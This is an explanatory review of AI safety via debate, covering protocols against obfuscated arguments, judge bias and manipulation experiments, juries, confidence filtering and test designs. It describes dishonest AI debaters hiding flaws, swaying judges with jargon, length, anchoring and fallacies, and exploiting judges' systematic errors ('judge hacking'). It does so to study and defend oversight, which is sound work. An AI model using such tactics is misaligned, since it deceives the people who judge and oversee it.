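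They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it if its conclusion were false. The argument must either be small enough to search or be so robust that its conclusion would be false only if it had many flaws. Each of the three repairs below takes one of these approaches.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which keeps the work manageable for both the judge and the honest debater. It uses the same moves as cross-examination, with Alice writing out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge, but its guarantee no longer depends on unlimited computing power.

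Obfuscation fails here because no step hides further work. The debaters have learned to predict human judgements, so Bob can predict whether a person would accept each step. Bob may need to make a million predictions to check a million-step argument, but a person needs to make only one judgement. The honest debater can win with little more computation than solving the problem takes, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

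People do not always give the same verdict on the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version of debate that allows for this. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the judge puts the question to human raters many times, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob does not dispute it, the two debaters jointly generate a random number to decide which verdict the argument continues with, so that neither can choose the verdict that suits them.

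This version works well only if small errors in the judgements cannot add up to a large error in the result. If no judgement's probability changes by more than a small amount, the probability of the result must change by less than K times that amount, where the number K limits how much errors can add up. Suppose a result depends on 1,000 judgements that must all come out "yes". Lowering the probability of each "yes" from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance of that result to about 37%, so K must be more than 600. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K.

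The published protocol also requires too many samples to be practical with human raters. Even with K = 1, the judge samples the disputed step roughly 20 million times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues aimed to show that this number does not grow with the length of the argument. They verified the theorem with a computer proof checker, using different constants.

The main drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this may be impossible. An AI system may solve a problem in a few steps by using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text, but a solution that people could check might be as long as all of that text.

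Suppose Alice's own reasoning has 1,000 steps, and she would need 1,000 smaller steps to justify each one to a person. The full argument would have a million steps. If she writes only the first 1,000 and expands the one that Bob disputes, she needs just 2,000 steps, but Bob can no longer check each step by predicting a person's verdict. Alice can then include steps that neither debater knows how to verify, one of them false, which allows obfuscated arguments again.

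One attempted remedy let Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims she can. In the factoring example, he could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He already knows the answer, so he could expose a false one. The remedy fails in general because Bob cannot always invent a question that looks like the real ones and whose answer he knows.

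In the job-training study, doubly-efficient debate would suit the code better than the choice of comparison group, because the author has already written all 6,000 lines and the critic can go through them. But if the author judges two groups comparable because it has learned from thousands of earlier studies, it may not be able to write down a complete justification.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

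The other two repairs let Alice split her claims again, but Bob no longer has to know which part is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes Alice the prover and Bob the estimator.

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is to be right.
2. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false smaller claims is.
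4. Alice picks one smaller claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That claim becomes the subject of the next round. In the last round, a human judgement settles it.

Alice starts with a small reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. She then gains by predicting Bob's errors. In each round, the scoring compares his probability for the current claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. If the two differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains on average in proportion to the difference, and she loses if they differ in the other direction. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

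Alice splits a false claim into 100 parts, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one part is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say so and give each part a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with his view that the whole claim is false, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them with it. If she instead says that 99% is too low for one part and asks the judge to settle it, she gains 0.01 when the part is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so she gains nothing from hiding a flaw that she cannot locate either.

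An honest Alice can still beat a Bob who doubts everything. She knows which parts are true and keeps choosing the part where his estimate is furthest off. Eventually, he must either contradict his earlier estimate or disagree with the human judgement. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so her gain then outweighs her earlier losses.

This strategy requires a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. When all 100 parts must be true, ρ is 100. Bob can then claim that a true conclusion is false while being off by only one percentage point on each part, which leaves Alice almost no error to exploit. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found the mistake and fixed it in a version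 dated July 2026.

Under the corrected theorem, an honest prover can secure a positive average score against any estimator if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every part. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can hold her average score close to zero, even if her argument is unstable. Instability therefore does not help a dishonest prover, but it can make an honest one lose when she has no stable argument for a true claim.

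"Comparable" computing power can still mean much more work for Bob. The bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five parts and a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time, not 100 as in the example.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists for any given Alice, but it constructs him using the correct answers, which nobody has. Training would have to find him some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her current strategy.

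Barnes admired the formal work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the first version, she wrote that the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. For her, the difficulty had always been telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol that may reject both can easily avoid being fooled. This seems a fair criticism of the title, but knowing which arguments a protocol must reject is still progress.

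### Rejecting fragile arguments

Li and colleagues later published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. She loses if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those parts. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random for the next round. If the debate reaches the last round, the judge checks whether Alice's final answer is right.

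Suppose a claim about statistics counts as true if at least 50 of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob can catch her without knowing which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, his chance is at least 17 in 66, or about one in four.

If Alice says that 50 papers support the claim, misreporting just one of them could decide the result. Checking one paper at random would catch her only one time in 50.

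| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest she must have misreported if the claim is false | Chance that one random pick catches her | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The sensitivity is 1 divided by the chance of catching her. It is formally called fractional block sensitivity, and it equals ρ in prover-estimator debate. If the rules limit the sensitivity to 4, Bob can reject the arguments with 55 and 50 papers without checking any of them. When some parts of an argument matter more than others, Bob can use a standard calculation to work out how often to pick each part.

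The benefit grows with the number of levels. If Alice splits every claim into 99 parts over three levels, she makes 99³ = 970,299 claims, as in the earlier example. But if every split has a sensitivity of at most 4, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of following a false claim at each level. Over three levels, a single debate therefore has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing a false conclusion. Repeating the debate 191 times raises the chance of catching Alice at least once to 95%. If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest Alice with correct answers never loses, so one defeat is enough to reject her claim.

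This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it applies to every individual question. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does, so Bob does not have to adapt to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Bob also needs to know much less, since he only has to understand how the parts support the conclusion.

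This rule requires repeated debates and rejects every true claim that has only fragile support. If the 6,000 lines of the job-training study must all be correct, the argument has a sensitivity of 6,000, and Bob can reject it even if the code is perfect. The author would need a different kind of support, such as nine separate analyses of the records. If all nine found an effect, and the official had agreed to accept the majority result, the sensitivity would be only 1.8. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that, for software, Alice should supply enough tests that her case does not depend on any one of them.

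Mathematical proofs are fragile too, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for the rest. They say it is optimistic to hope that all relevant problems can be divided this way.

### Why other rules cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also proved a limit on every protocol that can ask for people's verdicts but treats the judgement behind them as a black box. If the best available argument has a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, the number of questions any such protocol needs grows as ρᵈ. Their own protocol matches this rate.

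Suppose Bob is honest and helps the judge. They can see all of Alice's claims and can ask people a fixed number of questions about the claims at the bottom level. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at each, false claims can always be placed so that they change the conclusion but each question has, on average, at most a 1 in 64 chance of finding one. Six questions then have at most a 9% chance of finding one. To be right 95% of the time, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false, Bob and the judge need at least 58 questions.

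The limit includes the judgements that Bob predicts for himself. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs to check only one claim, but Bob may have to go through all 970,299 claims to choose it.

A better protocol would therefore need some information about how human judgement works. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt the classical single-system proofs to people. They leave open whether some other assumption about human judgement would help, or whether Bob could make more use of his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

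One condition for the single-system proofs in *How to Avoid Debate* is that a small fraction of wrong answers must not change the result. Li and colleagues point out that this is a special case of low sensitivity. If a result stays the same whenever fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong, its sensitivity is at most 4, and a checker can sample answers at random without an opponent. But the single-system method requires the whole computation to be fixed at the start, whereas a debater can decide how to split each claim when it comes up.

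### Evidence that shares the same weakness

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability to be common in empirical science and legal arguments, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, although Irving contributed to both papers. They doubt that existing protocols can handle a case where a developer must decide from a large body of research whether a new AI system is safe.

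Part of the difficulty is that the smaller questions may still be fuzzy. For example, experts could disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about the system awaiting release, and a wrong answer could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting the decision is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard how often this is true as an open question.

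The other difficulty is combining the answers. If each of the 66 papers has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that 17 or more are wrong is about 1 in 5,000. If all 66 rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, each paper looks just as reliable, but they may all fail together, and the chance that 17 or more are wrong is 1 in 10.

The definition of stability covers every pattern of errors, including errors with a common cause, and Bob's random pick works just as well when the misreported papers share a fault. But both protocols start from an agreed rule for combining the parts. If 60 of the 99 papers use the same data, a majority vote may be the wrong rule, since those 60 papers may deserve little more weight than a single paper. Bob could raise this, but the judge would then have to decide how much the shared data matters, which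 is itself a fuzzy question.

She may also not know that the papers share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. New information can suddenly change how the papers depend on one another, for example if an AI system acquires an ability that many of them assumed it lacked.

Brown-Cohen and Irving had acknowledged part of this problem in 2025. They proved that, under their original definition of stability, a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence. They asked whether a judge with three pieces of evidence could tell if the three were independent, and left this to experiments. In reply to a reader's question about biased judges, Irving wrote that debate is a faster way to carry out an evaluation that people could in principle do in full. If people's judgements would lead the full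 evaluation to the wrong answer, for example because they habitually count related papers as separate evidence, debate may well reach the same wrong answer.

Barnes thinks obfuscated arguments might be less of a problem in practice, because they may be hard to construct for most claims and honest debaters may usually be able to find a short, stable argument. She thinks it plausible that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving agrees with her and adds that later experiments were too weak to detect the problem.

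Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to reduce how much evidence has to be combined. An AI agent would study a large body of research and produce a few new pieces of work that capture what it had learned. A second agent would see only the new work and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its success would determine the first agent's score. People could then check a few results instead of thousands. Asking an agent to select the most important papers would be easier, but people would have to trust its selection.

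They also suggest testing new protocols on questions that only experts can answer, where the pieces of evidence are related in complicated ways. Researchers could then use the experts' answers as ground truth to measure whether a protocol helps non-experts combine the evidence correctly.

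## Choosing and preparing the judge

Every rule described so far leaves the last step to a judge. The theory assumes that she gets this step right and isn't influenced by anything else, such as how well each side writes, who speaks last or what she believed beforehand. When the official judged the job-training study, she had to calculate two averages correctly and reject the study on that basis, even if she had always liked the programme and found the author more eloquent than the critic.

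### Belief bias

The last step can be small and still contain words the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. The debaters, Alice and Bob, both accept that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. But Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that Alice has contradicted herself, and rule for Bob.

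The judge has to follow the logic of the argument and ignore whether its conclusion sounds true. People often fail at this because of belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion instead of whether it is valid. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds valid because roses are flowers, but the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers, since dogs need water too.

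Belief bias is a particular problem for debate because each debate follows a single line of argument. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's best reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The debate may end before Bob can persuade the judge of those premises.

Irving and colleagues suggested five ways to improve judging in 2018: take a majority vote of several judges, give better judges more weight, change the instructions or the situation, set aside questions that people judge badly, and teach people to judge better. They found some support in psychology. In one study, cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted people's belief bias. In another, people scored higher on science tests when they were instructed to say what they knew rather than what they believed. Other findings were less helpful. Studies conflicted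 on whether time pressure makes belief bias worse, and one found less belief bias in people feeling strong negative emotions.

Skilled debaters would also try to influence the judge's belief bias. Irving and colleagues expected this to help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and to hurt otherwise.

### The case for experiments on judges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments on people could show whether people judge well enough. They thought of debate as an amplifier, so that a judge who is biased but willing to change her mind can reach better verdicts with debate than she could alone. A judge who readily accepts anything that confirms her bias may do worse, because debaters will learn to supply it. Debate may therefore work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. They called this an intuition, and warned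 that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many.

Language models could not yet hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as debaters. In one of their informal trials, a layperson judging a debate about theoretical computer science misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on another question, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who read the transcript identified the honest debater.

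In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", similar to the amateur "superforecasters" who predict world events better than many professionals. In the forecasting research, brief training in probability still improved people's predictions one to two years later. Developers can also train the people they study and drop those who judge badly, which most social scientists cannot do.

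The proposed experiments have to measure how judges perform against good debaters. If the dishonest debaters are unpractised, honest debaters may win for reasons that would not apply against a trained AI system. The experiments described next all use AI debaters, but none fully meets this condition.

### Debates with a manipulated side

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) tests whether style alone can move a judge. Liu and colleagues produced 68 debates about four detective stories, each with a known culprit. Every story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, in which one side used one of four techniques:

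- anchoring the reader on information from earlier in the debate
- making the argument longer
- including logical fallacies
- using professional-sounding jargon

The side accusing the real culprit used the technique in half of the manipulated debates, and the side accusing an innocent suspect used it in the other half. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus if their verdict was correct.

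On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. A shift of 8.6 points would turn an even split among judges into about 59 to 41. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the techniques work as a group, but not that any particular one does.

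Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for persuasiveness. Six AI models judged each manipulated version, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Unselected rhetoric might have a smaller effect, but a trained debater's rhetoric would also be selected, because training favours whatever persuades the judge.

The design probably also makes debate look weaker than it is. The researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and kept the opponent's from the ordinary debate. The opponent therefore could not point out fallacies or explain jargon in the new wording, although such replies are the main protection that debate offers.

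Pointing out the manipulation might have helped. After giving their verdicts, 30% of the participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants may also have been more likely to call a side biased if they had already rejected it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, with the accusing side first in two stories and second in two others, so some of the gap may come from differences in how hard the stories were rather than from speaking order.

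### Debates against what people already believe

Also in October 2026, Carro and colleagues asked whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aviation. Claude Opus 4.5 debated both sides. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, and each person judged one debate or consultancy.

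About half of the people in each condition held a true general belief about the topic, and the rest held a false one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also be wrong about how the United States regulated them. Suppose judges with the true belief get 70% of the specific questions right and those with the false belief get 20%. With equal numbers of each, the average before the debate is 45%. The low starting figures in this study therefore reflect how the researchers balanced the groups, not what the public knows. The balance lets the researchers see both how often debate corrects people and how often it misleads them.

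Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, where one system argues unopposed, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

The gain of 16.3 points may overstate the benefit of debate. Judges in the debate group started at 41.3%, so they would have improved to 50% just by tossing a coin. The consultancy group started at 51.3%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. Comparing only the final figures gives debate a smaller lead of about nine points.

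Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar benefit among people whose accuracy started above 50%. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over 448 consultancies.

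Debate raised the sceptics' accuracy from 62.0% to 69.0%, as large a gain as the others made, although the sceptics also improved with consultancy. Debate and consultancy differed most clearly among people with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. When a consultant argued against a right answer they had already given, they kept it only 39.5% of the time. An opponent seems to help partly by stopping people from giving up correct beliefs.

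### Can both results be right?

Debate can make people more accurate on average even if style still influences them. Carro and Rahman compared judges before and after a debate, and Liu compared debates that differed only in how one side argued. A judge's accuracy might rise from 41% to 58% after a debate but have risen further if the debate had contained no jargon.

An 8.6-point advantage may decide few individual debates, but it appears consistently, so training over thousands of debates rewards the style that produces it. If both debaters learn the same techniques, their advantages may cancel out. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because only one side used a technique in each manipulated debate.

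None of these studies tested a debater that had spent a long time learning to exploit a particular judge. Liu's debaters followed instructions to use a technique, while Carro's and Rahman's argued their assigned positions. The positive results are a good reason to try debate with human judges, with precautions from the start because of the manipulation result.

### A person or a model

Human judges are slow and expensive, and Irving and Askell could not rule out that training would need tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short judgements. "AI safety via debate" (2018) proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. Developers could check the model's verdicts by showing the same debates to people.

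In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that human judges did better than AI judges under every protocol they tested. Newer models often know more than people, so they start from a much higher level. Carro and colleagues asked several models for their answers before and after a debate, without giving them any initial beliefs.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant? |
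|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so a debate could add little, and the debater defending the false answer could make a model abandon a correct one. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to evaluate their arguments. After the debate, Gemma, a small model, did worse than random guessing.

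The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may partly reflect how well the models followed instructions, because the researchers told them both to argue from the belief and to give it up for a good enough reason.

Rahman and colleagues made AI judges more accurate by giving them personas with the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona and 70.1% for human judges. Carro's similar judges showed no such advantage, so relying on personas would be risky.

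A developer should test a model judge on the kind of question it will decide, because a good general score is weak evidence that debate will help it. The judge must be able to verify a critic's claims, an ability that Elasky and colleagues examined in code and logic. It must also withstand debaters that learn its weaknesses, as those trained by Kenton and colleagues did. For important decisions, people should judge at least a random sample of the same debates, so that the developer notices when the human and model judges disagree.

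### Voting, discussion and juries

Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had judged separately. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest in the human experiments. The simplest form of weighting adds up the confidence on each side, so if two judges favour the author with confidences of 40 and 45 out of 100 and a third favours the critic with 90, the critic wins by 90 to 85.

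Most of that improvement came from the debates, not the voting. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so majority voting added about one point and weighting about four. If three judges with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 66.7% of the time. The researchers formed the voting groups from data they had already collected, so a new experiment would be a useful check.

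Discussing the debate as a group did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. UK AISI notes earlier research in which discussion had a disproportionately large effect on a group's accuracy, and lists the value of discussion for training as an open question.

Discussion among AI judges raised or lowered accuracy depending on who took part. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In mixed panels of seven judges, with different underlying models and personas, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The likely reason is conformity. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Carro and colleagues cannot say whether the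 models or the personas made the difference.

Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from expanding AI panels from three judges to seven. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best of ten three-model juries scored only 0.06 points above the best single judge, because the leading judges made mostly the same mistakes.

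These results matter for judge hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting a judge's errors. According to Carro and colleagues, the theoretical paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A jury that decides by majority vote offers little protection if the same argument fools most of its members.

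A jury needs members with different weaknesses, which is harder to arrange than different names or job titles. Some weaknesses may be almost universal. Irving worries about using oversight methods like debate for automated safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. A jury of safety researchers would probably share that hope. For now, the safest arrangement is to collect separate verdicts from varied judges and combine them by vote. If the judges also discuss the case, the developer should keep their first verdicts for comparison.

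### Instructions and training

A judge needs to know exactly what she is deciding. The layperson in Irving and Askell's first trial failed because of a misread question, and better arguments about the wrong question would not have helped. The employment office could ask the official to write down the disputed claim in her own words and let both debaters correct it before she rules.

Instructions can also direct the judge to evidence. In the detective stories, people who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. This doesn't show that telling people to look at physical evidence would help, since better judges may look there anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists, like those proposed for courtroom judges, that would have the debate judge assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counter-arguments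 before choosing a winner. With such a checklist, she would check the critic's claim about line 2,417 against the earnings records.

It may also help to hide which answer the AI system prefers. Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, describe the ideal judge as someone who starts neutral and does not know the system's preference. In their first study, people talked with a model that was right on 75% of the questions. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. Hiding the preferred answer is simple when there are two rival answers, but impossible in a debate about the job-training study, because the official knows which system wrote it. Her instructions should at least warn her not to treat the author's answer as the default.

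Training judges is promising, but little direct evidence supports it. Everyone in the detective experiment did a practice round with immediate feedback, and the manipulations still worked, so one round is evidently not enough. A longer course could use debates with known answers, including some where a polished argument is wrong, and the results would also identify the better judges. Irving and Askell warn that skill in one subject may not carry over to another. Choosing judges by how often they agree with the majority would also favour people who share the common biases.

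UK AISI cites research suggesting that judges do best when they decide very easy and very hard cases quickly and take longer over those in between, where more thought can change the result.

### Setting aside uncertain verdicts

Irving and Askell describe giving up on some questions as their "most powerful intervention". A developer can do this by asking judges how confident they are and discarding verdicts when that confidence is below a threshold.

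Keeping only high-confidence verdicts worked fairly well in Carro's human experiments. Overall, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. A minimum confidence of 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75.0%, but left just 27.6% of the verdicts. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the developer would keep 276, of which 207 would be right and 69 wrong. The 724 discarded verdicts would be less accurate but still have some value, since 406 of them would be right.

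One wrong verdict in four is still too many for a decision like extending the programme nationwide. For training, it may be worth discarding some verdicts to make the remaining set more accurate, but the developer has to check which questions the filter removes. If the official is confident about lines of code but never about comparison groups, the filter will remove every debate about comparison groups, and the agent will receive no correction on them.

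Confidence is also easy to inflate. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Rahman and colleagues scored their judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence was only slightly more informative than that after debates, and was misleading after consultancies. The developer should set the threshold using questions with known answers and recheck it as the debaters improve.

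### Planning for errors that nobody has found

Even carefully selected judges will make some systematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol that allows for them. It assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a share ε of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes.

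If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold despite errors in any set of questions of that size. If her whole case depends on one judgement, Bob can overturn that judgement and win. If it depends on a majority of nine separate judgements, he has to overturn at least five, which may exceed his allowance. This favours the same kind of robust argument as the protocols against obfuscation do, but here it protects against the judge's mistakes.

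A judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people are wrong on 1,000 out of a million ordinary questions, or 0.1%. If debaters learn to steer every debate to one of those 1,000, the judge will be wrong every time, despite her low error rate on ordinary questions. Developers could avoid this mismatch by measuring errors on the questions that debates produce. They can observe those questions once the debaters are trained, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

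A reader of Irving's proposal raised the opposite problem. If the share is a share of all possible questions, it may include every question relevant to a particular claim. Bob could then overturn them all, and Alice would lose even with a true claim and a good argument.

Another reader asked how to choose the error allowance ε without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers from larger teams of experts with more time, and use those to estimate the error rate. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

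## Testing whether debate improves the judgement

Even if the employment office chooses its rules and judge carefully, it may still not know whether debate improves the judge's verdicts. It cannot test this on the questions it most wants to settle, because nobody knows the right answers. Researchers therefore test debate on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not.

### Keeping the judge weaker than the debaters

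A test of debate is relevant to scalable oversight only if the debaters know more or reason better than the judge. Michael and colleagues trace the usual design, called sandwiching, to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The AI system is sandwiched between non-experts, who do worse than it on the task, and experts, who do better. The non-experts answer questions with the system's help, and the experts supply the correct answers for comparison. If the non-experts come close to the experts' results, the oversight method has made up for much of their lack of expertise.

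Experimenters can make the judge weaker by hiding evidence. For example, the debaters read a story, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Experimenters can also choose a judge less capable than the debaters, such as a smaller AI model, and show it everything. Hiding evidence is easier to control, because a judge who has never read the story can rarely guess the answer. But it is less like the problem facing the official, who already has all 6,000 lines of the job-training study and lacks the skill and time to assess them.

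### Choosing a fair comparison

If judges are right 84% of the time after a debate, the debate may have helped them a lot or not at all, depending on how often they would have been right without it. Researchers use several comparisons, each isolating a different part of what debate might contribute.

| Comparison | What the judge receives | What it means if debate does better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question, or the output to be judged | Some help is better than none |
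| Consultancy | One AI system arguing for one answer | Hearing an opponent helps |
| Double consultancy | Two systems arguing for rival answers without replying to each other | The replies help |
| One critique | An answer and a single assessment of it | Further rounds are worth their cost |

Experimenters also measure how well a judge does with full access to the evidence. Debate is not expected to beat that result, so it indicates how much debate could have improved the judgement.

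Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a worst-case version of training on human approval, in which a system tries to persuade a person who cannot check its answer. They told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. But in ordinary use, a good model is wrong much less than half the time.

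Whether debate does better than consultancy can depend on whether the consultant is assigned its answer or chooses it. In an invented example, a judge sides with the consultant 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right in 75% of cases. If it chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, she is right in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. A debate that makes her right 84% of the time is nine percentage points better than the first kind of consultancy and three points worse than the second, although a wrong consultant persuades her 40% of the time in both.

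The forced version is a reasonable test for developers who worry that a system might lie, but it is a poor guide to whether debate would improve on what they do now. To measure that, they need "open" consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it would have given anyway.

A lone consultant also gives the judge only one side, so debate may do better merely because she hears both. Comparing debate with double consultancy separates that benefit from the benefit of the debaters replying to each other.

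A judge may also learn more simply by reading more text, so Khan and colleagues let a consultant write twice as much per speech as each debater.

### The digit experiment

"AI safety via debate" (2018) reported the first test, which used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, but the judge, a neural network, did not. One program named the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, up to six in total, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The programs could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose to reveal misleading ones.

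With six randomly chosen pixels and no debate, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. With debate, its accuracy was 88.9%. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

These pairs of figures are not quite comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits without debate and between only two with debate. However, the researchers counted a picture as a success only if the true digit beat all nine possible lies. They also tried a harder version, in which the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one. This comparison is fairer because the judge chose among all ten digits with or without debate. Accuracy with debate was 74.4% for six pixels and 59.7% for four, still well above the results for random pixels.

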